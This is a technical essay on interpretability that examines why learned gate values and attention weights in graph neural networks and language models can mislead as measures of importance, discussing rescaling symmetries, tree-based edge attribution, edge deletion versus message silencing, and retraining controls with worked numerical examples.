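A network can multiply a gate by any positive number *c* and divide the message weight by *c* without changing the output, as long as the new gate stays between 0 and 1. *SWIM* (Hu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of this in a network that predicts which action a simulated robot took. The network receives the current state and the change in state over the next few steps. It multiplies each coordinate of the change, such as the height of a block, by a learned gate, and training penalizes the sum of the gates. Hu and colleagues note that shrinking all the gates by a common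 factor, and enlarging the next layer's weights to match, lowers the penalty without changing the predictions. The absolute size of the gates is therefore arbitrary. They add that this doesn't affect their method, which uses only the gates' relative sizes.

But the next layer has separate weights for each coordinate, so the same algebra works with a different factor for each one, and the predictions don't determine the gates' relative sizes either. In the two-block task, one version of the method gives a block's sideways position a gate of 0.95 and the robot gripper's height a gate of 0.88 when the penalty is weak. When the penalty is ten times stronger, the gates are 0.66 and 0.71, so the order reverses.

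The gates are still far from random. The sideways positions of the two blocks get almost equal gates at every penalty strength, as expected for two interchangeable objects. Every gate starts at 0.88, and training seems to use only part of the freedom that the algebra allows. Hu and colleagues trained the gates with a single random seed, so their results don't show how much the gates would vary across seeds.

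### What restricts the freedom

Multiplying every edge's gate by the same factor doesn't change how the edges rank by gate size. In Bresson and Laurent's design, all the edges in a round share one message matrix, so the network can't offset a small gate on one edge by raising that edge's weight. It can only rescale a whole channel, for example by halving the channel's gates on every edge and doubling the corresponding row of the matrix.

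Rescaling a channel preserves the order of the edges within it, but can change their order in a heatmap that averages over channels. In the earlier example of four edges with two channels each, the mean gates ranked the edges 2, 3, 1, 4. Halving every gate in the first channel and doubling that channel's messages leaves the prediction unchanged, but the mean gates become 0.28, 0.45, 0.48 and 0.15, so the ranking becomes 3, 2, 1, 4.

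If a gate is a fixed number for each edge type, the network can rescale it exactly. If the gate is instead the sigmoid of a score that depends on the nodes, adding a constant to the score multiplies small gates by a nearly constant factor but hardly changes gates near 1. For example, adding 0.69 to a score of −3 almost doubles the gate, from 0.047 to 0.090, but adding it to a score of 2 raises the gate only from 0.88 to 0.94.

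A penalty on gate size might seem to settle the matter, but a network can always reduce that penalty by shrinking the gates and enlarging the weights. Penalizing the weights as well prevents this. Suppose accurate predictions require the product *gw* to equal *p*, and training minimizes $\lambda g + \mu w^2$ subject to that requirement. The best gate is then

$$g = \left( \frac{2\mu p^2}{\lambda} \right)^{1/3}$$

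whenever this is below 1. With $2\mu = \lambda$, a product of 0.8 gives a gate of 0.86 and a weight of 0.93, while a product of 0.1 gives a gate of 0.22 and a weight of 0.46. The gates now have the same order as the products, although an eightfold difference between the products becomes only a fourfold difference between the gates. If the inputs are also on a common scale, the gates rank them by how strongly the sum responds to them.

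Sharing gates across layers is another restriction. Muhammad, Shivkant and Subramani (2026), in *Mask2Cause*, use a transformer to find out which of several time series influence each other. They learn one gate for each ordered pair of series and use it in every layer and every attention head. The gate enters inside the softmax:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{g_{ij} \, e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k g_{ik} \, e^{s_{ik}}}$$

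The network could offset a small gate only by raising the score for that pair in every layer and head. A factor common to all of a series' incoming gates would cancel out in this formula, but Muhammad and colleagues hold each series' gate on its own history close to 1, which fixes the scale of the others.

They also tried looser versions and measured the probability that a true causal link gets a higher gate than a false one. With separate gates for each layer, averaged after training, this probability fell from 0.82 to 0.66 on realistic data and from 0.99 to 0.77 on synthetic data. With shared gates that multiply the attention weights after the softmax, without rescaling them to sum to one, it was 0.74 on realistic data and 0.78 on synthetic data.

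These results fit the idea that gates become harder to interpret when other parts of the network can compensate for them. They don't establish it, because the gates inside the softmax also get a stronger training signal when they are small. On the realistic data, the drop from 0.82 to 0.74 is within the variation that Muhammad and colleagues report. They also compare the gates with the true links, as Resani and Shi do, rather than with the links the network relies on.

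### Scaling and selection

Even when all edges share the same message matrix, the size of a gate reflects two different effects. Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, separates them for language models that multiply each token's vector by a gate before attention adds the vectors up. For a plain sum of messages $m_u$ arriving at node *v*, the separation is

$$\sum_u g_{uv} \, m_u = G_v \sum_u \tilde{g}_{uv} \, m_u, \qquad G_v = \sum_u g_{uv}, \qquad \tilde{g}_{uv} = \frac{g_{uv}}{G_v}$$

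The formula divides every gate by the total $G_v$ and then multiplies the sum by $G_v$ again, so it holds whenever at least one gate is above zero. The total sets the overall size of the signal. The normalized gates $\tilde{g}_{uv}$ sum to one, as attention weights do, and they alone determine each neighbor's relative weight. In Wang's models, each gate is also multiplied by an attention weight, so the total is the attention-weighted average of the gates.

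Suppose three neighbors send messages of 1, 3 and −2, which add up to 2. If all three gates are 0.9, the gated sum is 1.8, and if all three are 0.1, it is 0.2. In both cases, each normalized gate is 1/3. A heatmap of the raw gates would show one neighborhood as highly important and the other as nearly irrelevant, even though the gates within each neighborhood are equal and so don't rank any neighbor above another.

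A sigmoid also links selection to scaling. The table shows the effect of adding the same constant to each of the scores 2, 1 and 0 from the first section.

| Added to each score | Gates | Total gate | Normalized gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.047, 0.018, 0.007 | 0.07 | 0.66, 0.25, 0.09 |
| 0 | 0.88, 0.73, 0.50 | 2.11 | 0.42, 0.35, 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 | 2.93 | 0.34, 0.34, 0.33 |

When the gates are nearly closed, the normalized gates almost equal the softmax weights for the same scores (0.67, 0.24 and 0.09). As the gates open, the normalized gates approach equal shares. If a network opens its gates to strengthen the signal, it can lose most of its selectivity, even if the scores differ as much as before. It could avoid this by keeping the gates small and making the messages larger, but then the heatmap would be dark everywhere.

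Wang measures selection by the standard deviation of the gates for a single query, which is zero when they are all equal. This measure depends on scale. Halving gates of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4 lowers their standard deviation from 0.19 to 0.09, although they normalize to 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 in both cases. Dividing the standard deviation by the gates' mean removes the difference.

Wang's trained gates both scale and select. In one model with 124 million parameters, where each gate depends on the length of the token's vector, the mean gate is 0.46 and the standard deviation is about 0.18. Punctuation, articles and conjunctions have the lowest average gates, from 0.36 to 0.43, while words such as "not" and "can" average between 0.50 and 0.56. Token identity accounts for 81% of the variation in the gates, so most of the selection favors the same tokens in any sentence and gives little information about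 what matters in a particular one.

Scaling can improve a network without any selection at all. Ordinary attention weights must sum to one, so an attention head has to output some average of the vectors even when none of them is useful. In one variant, Wang adds a learned constant to the denominator of the softmax:

$$\alpha_t = \frac{e^{s_t}}{e^{b} + \sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

With scores of 2, 1 and 0 and *b* = 1, every weight shrinks to 80% of its usual value, but their ratios stay the same. Wang trained models with and without this constant and compared their losses on held-out text, measured in nats, the natural-logarithm unit of prediction error. The constant lowered the loss by 0.0185 at 10 million parameters and by 0.0052 at 124 million. At 350 million, the average reduction was 0.0103, but it varied too much across three seeds to be reliable.

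Adding the length-based gates to these models brought no further gain at 10 million parameters and a further gain of 0.0036 nats at 124 million. All these gains are small next to losses of 3 to 4 nats, but the smallest models got their whole improvement from a change that can't favor one input over another. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has the same kind of constant in each head. On average, the constant takes up 34% of the attention in one type of layer and 48% in the other.

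### Correcting for the number of neighbors

In a graph, scaling can have a mundane purpose. Suppose a network adds up its messages, but the correct prediction depends on the average message. It can get the average by giving every edge into a node with *n* neighbors a gate of 1/*n*. A sigmoid produces this value exactly when the score is $-\ln(n-1)$:

$$\sigma\big(-\ln(n-1)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + (n-1)} = \frac{1}{n}$$

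The score is 0 for a node with two neighbors and about −2.2 for a node with ten, so a network can compute such gates if the node's state contains the number of its neighbors. That number can be in the state from the start, as an input feature, or after one round of summing messages.

If a network used its gates only to turn a sum over neighbors into an average, every edge into a node with two neighbors would have a gate of 0.5, and every edge into a node with ten would have a gate of 0.1. These values correctly reflect that one message out of ten changes an average less than one message out of two. But they would be the same whatever the messages contained, so they don't show which neighbors matter. A chemist or sociologist who saw them on a heatmap might wrongly conclude that the network had learned to give less weight to information from crowded neighborhoods.

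The pattern reverses when a network averages its messages but the correct prediction depends on their sum. If no node has more than ten neighbors, a gate of *n*/10 on each edge into a node with *n* neighbors turns the average into a tenth of the sum, which a later layer can multiply by ten. The edges into nodes with the most neighbors then have the largest gates. Comparing gates within one neighborhood avoids both mistakes, because all the edges into a node get the same correction.

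### Gates placed after the sum

A single gate on a whole sum of messages, like the one in *SiGMA*, can't rank the messages, because it multiplies them all by the same factor. Separate gates for each component of the sum can affect which input has the most influence. If one neighbor sends (1, 0) and another sends (0, 1), gates of 0.9 and 0.1 after the sum let through mostly the first neighbor's message. But because each gate applies to a component rather than a neighbor, finding out which neighbor has more influence requires looking at the messages too.

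*Capacity-Controlled Global Attention for Graph Transformers* (Liu, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) compares three places for a sigmoid gate. The network combines ordinary message passing with attention from each atom to all the atoms in the molecule, and the gate applies only to the attention. The network predicts a solubility-related property, measured by mean absolute error, and whether a molecule inhibits HIV, measured by the same accuracy score that Ma and colleagues used (higher is better).

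| What the gate multiplies | Can it treat inputs to one sum differently? | Solubility error | HIV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no gate) | – | 0.070 | 78.80 |
| Scores, before the softmax | Yes | 0.074 | 77.95 |
| Vectors, before the sum | Yes | 0.066 | 80.12 |
| The sum | No | 0.059 | 82.47 |

The gate that improved predictions the most can't rank the inputs, so better predictions with a gate are not evidence that its values show which inputs are important.

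Liu and colleagues think a gate on the vectors does less well because attention's weighted average absorbs it. Wang's formula shows that this can't be the whole reason, because such a gate can also shrink the output. If every vector is 1, any attention weights that sum to one give an output of 1, but gates of 0.1 on the vectors reduce it to 0.1. A more likely reason is that the gate on the vectors depends on the sending atom, so it is the same for every receiver. The gate after the sum depends on the receiving atom, so it can reduce everything that atom receives when none of it is useful. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, since it changes the gate's position and the atom it depends on at once.

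Liu and colleagues report that their trained gates have a mean of 0.58 on the solubility task, with 12.3% below 0.1 and 8.7% above 0.9. The mean falls from 0.71 in the first of the ten layers to 0.51 in the fifth, then rises to 0.62 in the last. The gates start near 0.62, so training hardly changes their overall mean and mainly changes how widely they vary.

Some of these figures are inconsistent. In the last layer, the mean of 0.62 and the reported shares of very small and very large gates imply a standard deviation of at least 0.18, but the paper gives 0.17. Averaging over seeds may explain the gap, but the figures are best treated as approximate.

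Liu and colleagues interpret average gates near 0.3 in some heads as strong suppression and those near 0.8 in others as near pass-through. The rescaling argument undermines this comparison, because the network later multiplies each head's gated output by weights learned for that head. A head with an average gate of 0.3 can therefore contribute more than one with 0.8. Comparing one component of one head across atoms is safer, because the same later weights apply to every atom.

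### Testing for scaling and selection separately

The split into total gate and normalized gates suggests two tests on a trained network. One replaces each gate with the mean gate of its neighborhood, which keeps the total and removes the selection:

$$g'_{uv} = \frac{1}{|N(v)|} \sum_{w \in N(v)} g_{wv}$$

The other rescales the gates so that they have the same total *T* at every node, which keeps the selection and removes the differences in scaling:

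$$g''_{uv} = T \, \frac{g_{uv}}{\sum_{w \in N(v)} g_{wv}}$$

Suppose nodes *v* and *w* each receive two messages, 2 and 1, and the prediction is the difference between their gated sums. *T* is the average total gate of the two nodes, 0.8.

| | Gates at *v* | Sum at *v* | Gates at *w* | Sum at *w* | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned gates | 0.9, 0.3 | 2.1 | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Neighborhood means | 0.6, 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
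| Fixed total | 0.6, 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.4, 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.2 |

Removing selection lowers the prediction only from 1.5 to 1.2, while removing the differences in scaling lowers it to 0.2. The gates at *v* favor one neighbor, but the prediction depends mostly on *v* receiving more signal than *w*.

If replacing the gates with their means changes nothing, the gates may be nearly equal within each neighborhood, or the messages may be so similar that it doesn't matter which gets the larger gate. Reporting the spread of the gates along with the result distinguishes these cases. In a network with several rounds, the experimenter also has to decide whether to freeze the later gates, as in the shuffling test.

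Using the same *T* for every node also removes any correction for the number of neighbors. Making *T* proportional to the number of neighbors would instead make the node's signal grow with that number, as in a plain sum. Rescaling can also push a gate above 1, which a sigmoid cannot output, so a large change in the prediction may partly reflect a signal unlike any in training.

When each edge type has its own message weights, replacing gates with their mean can give different test results for networks with identical predictions, because the split between gate and message weight is arbitrary. In the two equivalent networks described earlier, the mean gate is 0.5. Substituting it gives $2x_A + 0.5x_B$ in network 1 and $0.5x_A + 2x_B$ in network 2. Averaging the gates only among edges of the same type avoids this problem.

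An experimenter can also train a new network under either restriction, though this doesn't test the original network. Wang trained language models with the length-based gate and a total fixed at one, placing the gate inside the softmax as Muhammad and colleagues did. The gates opened almost completely, with means of 0.987 to 0.999. The gain over having no gate was −0.0017, 0.0017 and −0.0001 nats at the three model sizes, compared with 0.0037 to 0.0069 when the same gate could also scale the output. Wang concludes that selection by the gate has no measurable benefit on its own.

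This result may not carry over to message passing. Ordinary attention can already favor some tokens through its scores, so a gate that only selects adds little. In a graph network that sums its messages, gates may be the only way to favor one neighbor over another for a particular input.

### Measuring the weighted vector

The obvious remedy is to measure what the network adds to the sum. As Wang recounts, Kobayashi and colleagues observed in *Attention is not only a weight* (2020) that an input's contribution to an attention head depends on the product of its attention weight and the norm (length) of its vector. The corresponding scores for attention weights and gates are

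$$\| \alpha_u m_u \| = \alpha_u \| m_u \| \qquad \text{and} \qquad \| g_{uv} \odot m_u \|$$

Edge A's score is $0.8|x_A|$ in both equivalent networks, so the arbitrary split between gate and message no longer affects it.

The correction is large in practice, because language models often put heavy attention on short vectors. In Wang's 350-million-parameter model with ordinary attention, the shortest quarter of the vectors gets 46% of the attention. The first token alone gets 11%, but its vector is only 0.36 times the typical length. If those averages held in a single head, the first token would account for about 4% of the combined length of the weighted vectors. The model has to put its attention somewhere, so it puts the spare attention on a vector that adds little.

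A large contribution can have no effect on the prediction. Suppose the contributions to a node are (5, 0), (−5, 0) and (0, 1). The first two have the largest norms, but they cancel, so the sum is (0, 1). Removing both would leave the sum unchanged, although removing only one would change it a great deal. If both carry information from the same distant node, the effects of changing that node may also cancel.

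Later layers can also ignore a contribution. If the next layer uses only the second component, removing (5, 0) alone changes nothing. A function that replaces negative values with zero can hide a contribution too. If contributions of −5, −4 and 1 add up to −8, the output is 0, and it is still 0 without the −5.

Wang added noise to the shorter half of the vectors in a 124-million-parameter model with ordinary attention, varying the source of the noise but not its length. Random noise raised the loss by 0.032 nats, while noise copied from the vectors of other texts raised it by 0.48, fifteen times as much. Later layers evidently respond far more strongly to some directions than to others, and a norm doesn't measure direction.

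The rescaling argument also applies to the norms of the contributions. Suppose two neighbors contribute (3, 0) and (0, 2), and the next layer multiplies the first component by 1 and the second by 2. Their effects on the output are 3 and 4, although the first contribution has the larger norm. Another network could halve the first component and double the weight that the next layer gives it. The contributions would then be (1.5, 0) and (0, 2), so the second would have the larger norm, but the effects would still be 3 and 4.

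Multiplying each contribution by the next layer's weights gives the right answer here because everything after the sum is linear. In a deeper network, the gradient can replace those weights, but it describes only the effect of small changes. The problem also occurs outside contrived examples. *Gate-Based Feature Importance in Simulation-Based Inference for EEG* scored each feature by multiplying its gate by the size of its input, and the feature whose removal reduced accuracy most still ranked last or second to last.

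## What the importance of an edge means in a graph network

A graph network with three layers computes three weights or gates for each direction of every edge, and more if it has several attention heads. A heatmap shows each edge in one color, so drawing one requires combining these numbers. Shin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks*, found that earlier studies of graph attention had at best averaged the weights over the layers. Averaging ignores that a weight in the first layer affects the prediction only through the edges that carry its signal onward, while a weight in the last layer affects only the node at the end of its edge.

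### Following an edge through the layers

Suppose a graph has three nodes in a row, *t*, *u* and *v*, and a two-layer graph attention network makes a prediction about *v*. In each layer, every node also attends to itself through a self-loop. The attention weights into each node sum to one.

| Edge | Layer 1 weight | Layer 2 weight | Average | Tree score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *u*→*v* | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.86 |
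| *v*→*v* | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| *t*→*u* | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.27 |
| *u*→*u* | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.075 | 0.015 |
| *v*→*u* | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.075 | 0.015 |

The last column uses the method of Shin and colleagues, which they call GATT. It has four steps:

1. Start from *v*'s final state and trace the computation backward. The final state combines the layer 1 states of *v* and *u*, which in turn combine the inputs of *t*, *u* and *v*. The result is a computation tree with *v* at its root.
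2. Find every place where an edge occurs in the tree. The edge *u*→*v* occurs in layer 2, and also in layer 1, where the self-loop *v*→*v* carries its signal on to the root.
3. At each place, multiply the edge's weight by the weights of all the later edges on the way to the root. This gives 0.30 for layer 2 and 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56 for layer 1.
4. Add up the results, which gives 0.86.

The edge *t*→*u* affects *v* only through layer 1, and its signal then continues along *u*→*v*, so its score is 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.27. Its layer 2 weight of 0.80 changes *u*'s final state, which never reaches *v*. Averaging the edge's weights across layers still includes the 0.80, so it ranks *t*→*u* first.

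For a network with *L* layers, the score of the edge *i*→*j* for a prediction about *v* is

$$\phi_{ij}^{v} = \sum_{m=1}^{L} \big[ A^{(L)} A^{(L-1)} \cdots A^{(m+1)} \big]_{v,j} \, A^{(m)}_{j,i}$$

where $A^{(m)}_{j,i}$ is the weight that *j* gives to *i* in layer *m*. The product in brackets adds up all the routes from *j* to *v* through the later layers. For the last layer, it is 1 if *j* is *v* and 0 otherwise.

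Suppose that every input is 1, the weights stay fixed, and the layers only take weighted sums. The output at *v* is then 1. Silencing *u*→*v* in both layers leaves 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.14, so the output falls by 0.86, which equals the edge's score. Silencing the self-loop *v*→*v* in both layers leaves 0.30, a fall of 0.70, although its score is 0.84. The score is larger because one route uses the self-loop in both layers, and the score counts that route twice.

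He, Rafiey and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, describe the general pattern. If a network has no non-linear functions, the output depends linearly on the strength of an edge in any one layer, so the gradient and the effect of removal agree. The strength of the edge in all layers together can have a non-linear effect even in such a network. If we multiply the self-loop's weight by ω in both layers, the output is

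$$0.14\,\omega^2 + 0.56\,\omega + 0.30$$

The slope at ω = 1 is 0.84, which is the tree score, but the fall from ω = 1 to ω = 0 is 0.70. An edge therefore has a simple effect in each layer, but these effects don't always add up to the effect of the whole edge.

The tree score also leaves out the node states and the matrices that transform them. In a real network, a route with large weights may carry a short vector, or one that doesn't affect the output of later layers. The objections to unweighted heatmaps therefore apply at every step of the route.

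The same sum works for scalar gates. Tree scores for attention always add up to the number of layers (2.00 in the table), because the weights into each node sum to one, but gate scores have no fixed total, so a score of 0.5 may be large for one node and small for another. The method doesn't work if each channel has its own gate, because the message matrix mixes the channels between layers and there is no single product of gates along a route.

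### How well the tree scores match the network

Shin and colleagues tested the scores on graphs of citations and web pages. For 100 nodes in each dataset, they weakened one edge at a time and measured how much the probability of the predicted class dropped. The table gives the Pearson correlation between this drop and each edge's score in two-layer networks. GAT is the original graph attention network, and GATv2 is a later version that computes attention scores differently.

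| Dataset | GAT, tree score | GAT, average | GATv2, tree score | GATv2, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Citeseer | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Pubmed | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Arxiv | 0.78 | 0.08 | 0.05 | −0.06 |
| Cornell | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Texas | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.08 | −0.04 |
| Wisconsin | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

In GAT, the tree score is far better than the average. In GATv2, the tree score is only weakly related to the effect, though it still predicts well which edges will change the predicted class. Even in GAT, the high correlations on some datasets come mostly from a few edges with large effects. On Arxiv, Kendall's τ between the score and the effect is only 0.20, so the score doesn't reliably rank most edges by their effect.

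Shin and colleagues conclude that these networks are "highly explainable" with the right calculation. But part of the method's success may have little to do with what the attention learned. An edge next to the target node occurs more often in the tree than a distant one, and weakening it has a larger effect. Adding up the raw weights at every place where an edge occurs in the tree, without multiplying by later weights, already raises the correlation on Cora from 0.18 to 0.77. In the network that they use to introduce the method, all the last-layer weights into the target node are close to 0.25, an equal share for each of its four inputs. A tree score with equal weights in place of the learned ones would show how much the learned weights add, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

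The way they weaken an edge is also questionable. They set its score to zero before the softmax, because deleting the edge could produce an unfamiliar graph and setting its weight to zero would leave weights that don't sum to one. But softmax weights depend on the differences between scores, so setting a score to zero doesn't always lower its weight. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the third input has a weight of 0.09, and setting its score to zero changes nothing. With scores of −1, −2 and −3, the weights are the same as before, but setting the third score to zero raises that input's weight from 0.09 to 0.67, so the test would strengthen the edge instead of weakening it.

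This may explain part of the gap between GAT and GATv2, because GAT shrinks negative scores toward zero before the softmax, while GATv2 can produce strongly negative ones. Shin and colleagues instead explain the gap by the fact that GAT's attention ranks possible neighbors in the same order for every receiving node, which makes the effect of the weights more predictable.

Their main tests use a single attention head. With more heads, they average the weights across heads, and the match often gets worse. In three-layer GATs on Pubmed, the correlation falls from 0.85 with one head to 0.60 with eight. This fits Cohen-Wang and colleagues' finding that averaging mixes useful heads with useless ones.

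Shin and colleagues also tried two artificial tasks where the correct edges are known. In one, the network predicts how far each node is from the nearest infected node, and the correct edges are those on the path between them. In GAT, the chance that a correct edge scores higher than an incorrect one was 0.998 for the tree score and 0.879 for the average. In GATv2, it was 0.863 for the tree score and 0.472 for the average, which is slightly worse than guessing. The weights can therefore reveal the right path when they are combined properly. This is indirect evidence of faithfulness, because Shin and colleagues compared the scores with the task's correct edges and not with the network's response.

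### Deleting an edge or silencing its message

To check an edge's score against the effect of removing the edge, researchers must choose how to remove it, because closing its gate and deleting it can have different effects. Di Mauro and colleagues compare deleting an edge, which makes the network recompute averages, degrees and attention weights for the remaining edges, with silencing it, which sets its message to zero but leaves the other edges' coefficients unchanged.

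Suppose a node averages messages of 6, 3 and 0 from its neighbors *a*, *b* and *c*. The average is 3.

| Removed edge | Message | Average after deleting | Change | Average after silencing | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 6 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 1 | −2 |
| *b* | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| *c* | 0 | 4.5 | +1.5 | 3 | 0 |

Silencing makes *b* more important than *c*, whose message is already zero. Deletion makes *c* as important as *a*, and *b* irrelevant because its message equals the average. If we remove both *b* and *c*, the average is 6 after deletion and 2 after silencing. The removed messages add nothing in either case, so the difference comes entirely from *a*'s coefficient, which rises from 1/3 to 1 when the other edges are deleted but stays at 1/3 when they are silenced.

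The effect of closing a gate depends on where the gate is applied. If it multiplies a message after the network has fixed the averaging coefficients, closing it removes the message without changing the other edges' weights. If the network divides each gate by the sum of the gates, or places the gate inside a softmax as Muhammad and colleagues do, closing it has the same effect on the other edges as deleting the edge. Setting a score to zero, as Shin and colleagues do, does neither, because the edge keeps some weight.

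Di Mauro and colleagues measured how much the choice matters in trained networks for classifying graphs. They ranked edges by integrated gradients, a method that gradually turns edges on from 0 to 1 and adds up the gradients along the way. They computed one ranking by turning edges on before normalization, as in deletion, and another by turning on the messages after normalization, as in silencing. For each ranking, they then removed the top 10% to 50% of edges, both by deletion and by silencing, and recorded how far the logit of the predicted class fell. A larger fall means that the network depends more on the removed edges, under that definition of removal.

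They could compare the rankings in 11 combinations of a dataset and an architecture that normalizes its messages, with 40 trained networks for each combination. In nine of the 11, each ranking caused the larger fall under its own kind of removal, so in most cases the two tests give opposite results about which ranking is more faithful. In the other two, the ranking based on silencing did better on average under both kinds of removal. These counts compare the rankings' scores, and the paper doesn't report how many pairs of edges the rankings ordered differently.

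As a control, the experiment included nine combinations with networks that only add up their messages, where deleting an edge and silencing it should give the same logit. The logits matched to within 0.00001, so the disagreements elsewhere aren't errors in the code.

The result was weaker for GNNExplainer, the method Dietrich applied to aspirin. Di Mauro and colleagues built its rankings in both ways, and each ranking did better under its own kind of removal in only four of the 11 combinations. Rerunning GNNExplainer on the same graph often gave a quite different ranking, so they treat this part as exploratory.

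The word "edge" is ambiguous here because a chemical bond appears in the network as two directed edges, one for each direction, which an experimenter can score and remove separately or together. When Di Mauro and colleagues grouped the two directions, each ranking did better under its own kind of removal in all 11 combinations, compared with nine without grouping.

They don't consider either kind of removal correct in general. Deletion suits questions about the graph, such as what the network would predict if two people weren't friends. When the graph is a molecule, though, deleting an edge can produce one that couldn't exist. Silencing is better suited to questions about the computation, such as whether the network uses a message that a gate lets through, but it can put the network in internal states that never occurred in training.

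### What a trained network relies on and what the task needs

Both interventions leave the rest of the trained network unchanged, so they show what that network relies on, but not whether a retrained network could do without the edge, as in the earlier example of the Celsius column. The rest of a network can adapt even when no other input duplicates the missing one. Suppose a trained network multiplies its input by −1 twice, so the output equals the input. It relies on the first factor, because replacing that factor with 1 gives every output the wrong sign. But a new network trained with the first factor fixed at 1 would learn 1 for the second factor too, and its outputs would be correct.

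In *Learned, Relied Upon, or Necessary?*, Liu (2026) tested this distinction on sheaf networks. These networks learn matrices, called restriction maps, that transform each message as it passes along an edge. Restriction maps are more general than gates. A gate with a separate value for each channel acts like a diagonal matrix with entries between 0 and 1, while a restriction map can also mix channels, reverse signs and enlarge a message.

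In an artificial task, Liu gave the network eight noisy copies of a signal, rotated by different angles. The network could learn a separate map for each copy before averaging them. The table shows the network's accuracy with the learned maps, with those maps replaced by the identity (which leaves a vector unchanged), and with a new classifier trained without maps. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Angles cover | Learned maps | Maps replaced after training | Trained without maps |
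|---|---|---|---|
| No rotation | 0.998 | 0.773 | 0.999 |
| Three-quarters of a circle | 0.998 | 0.642 | 0.983 |
| A full circle | 0.998 | 0.497 | 0.491 |

The maps are necessary for the task only when the rotated signals cancel in the average. With no rotation, they are unnecessary, but removing them from the trained network still lowers its accuracy by 0.225. Training had spread the solution over the maps and the final layer, so the final layer no longer worked alone.

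Liu then trained sheaf networks on five real graphs and changed their maps in three ways: replacing every map with the identity, shuffling the maps among the edges, and giving every edge its layer's average map. The table shows the average drop in score over ten splits of the data. The score is accuracy for the first two datasets and, for the others, the chance that the network ranks a positive example above a negative one.

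| Dataset | Identity | Shuffled | Layer mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman-Empire | 0.323 | 0.260 | 0.249 |
| Amazon-Ratings | 0.237 | 0.125 | 0.133 |
| Questions | 0.122 | 0.025 | 0.019 |
| Tolokers | 0.194 | 0.094 | 0.090 |
| Minesweeper | 0.371 | 0.110 | 0.072 |

The second column is close to a permutation test on edges. In Jain and Wallace's text classifiers, shuffling the attention weights often changed the output very little. Here, shuffling lowered the scores of all 50 trained networks, although the drop on Questions was small. These networks therefore depend on which map is on which edge.

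To test whether the tasks need this, Liu trained new networks under different restrictions. One control learned a map for each edge but shuffled the maps each time the network ran, so no edge consistently got its own. Another learned a single pair of maps per layer and used it on every edge. A third added layers to this shared pair so that the network had about as many parameters as the full one.

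| Dataset | Full network | Fresh shuffles | Shared maps | Shared maps, extra layers | No maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman-Empire | 0.845 | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.805 | 0.774 |
| Amazon-Ratings | 0.478 | 0.476 | 0.446 | 0.435 | 0.431 |
| Questions | 0.772 | 0.775 | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.730 |
| Tolokers | 0.846 | 0.849 | 0.840 | 0.842 | 0.841 |
| Minesweeper | 0.935 | 0.926 | 0.948 | 0.947 | 0.945 |

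The full network beats every control only on Roman-Empire, where it scores 0.8445, against 0.7771 to 0.8054 for the three controls just described. A network with diagonal maps, the maps most similar to gates, comes closest at 0.816.

Minesweeper is the opposite case. Replacing the maps with the identity hurts the trained network more there than on any other dataset, yet a network trained without maps does slightly better than the full one. A reader who saw only the first table would conclude that the maps matter most on Minesweeper.

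On Amazon-Ratings, Questions and Tolokers, networks with freshly shuffled maps do as well as the full network, within the margin of error, so a network for these tasks doesn't have to learn which edge gets which map. Having a variety of maps does help on the first two, where a single shared pair of maps does clearly worse. A heatmap of the full network's maps would show an assignment of maps to edges that the network relies on but that isn't necessary for the task.

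Whether a network needs edge-specific maps also depends on its architecture and on the alternatives tested. In an older sheaf network, full maps scored only 0.695 on Roman-Empire, with large variation between splits, while a network without maps but with extra layers scored 0.804. Edge-specific maps therefore have an advantage on Roman-Empire in one architecture, and a control that Liu didn't try might remove it.

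The importance of a group of edges can also be misleading about single edges. On Roman-Empire, using the average map on edges between nodes of different classes lowers accuracy by 0.255, while using it on edges within a class lowers accuracy by only 0.011. But the first group has 62,766 directed edges and the second has 3,088, so the loss per edge is about the same.

Retraining can test whether a network needs particular edges, as well as whether it needs edge-specific maps. *GInX-Eval* (2023) retrains networks on graphs with the top-ranked edges removed. On all but one of the datasets with known correct edges, removing random edges lowered performance about as much as removing the correct ones. One reason the paper gives is that the correct edges may correlate with others, so random removal also disrupts what the network can learn. Similar drops in performance therefore don't prove that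 the correct edges carry no special information.

### Which questions a gate value can answer

The analysis by He and colleagues shows how much a gate leaves out even in a single layer. In a network with no non-linear functions, where each node's state is a single number, the contribution of the edge *i*→*j* in one layer to the prediction is a product of three factors:

$$C_{ij} = r_j \, p_{ij} \, x_i$$

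Here $x_i$ is the sender's state before the layer, $p_{ij}$ is how strongly the edge passes it on, and $r_j$ is how strongly the receiver's new state affects the prediction. If the gates are fixed, the edge's gate in that layer is part of $p_{ij}$ only. It is the fraction of a message that gets through in that layer. Measuring how much the prediction relies on the message also requires $x_i$ and $r_j$, and measuring how much it relies on the edge as a whole requires the edge's gates in every layer and all the routes onward to the prediction. Predicting the effect of deleting the edge further requires recomputing any averages or attention weights.

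A gate of exactly zero is more informative because it makes the whole product zero, whatever the other factors are. If an edge's gate is zero in every layer, silencing the edge changes nothing, although deleting it might.

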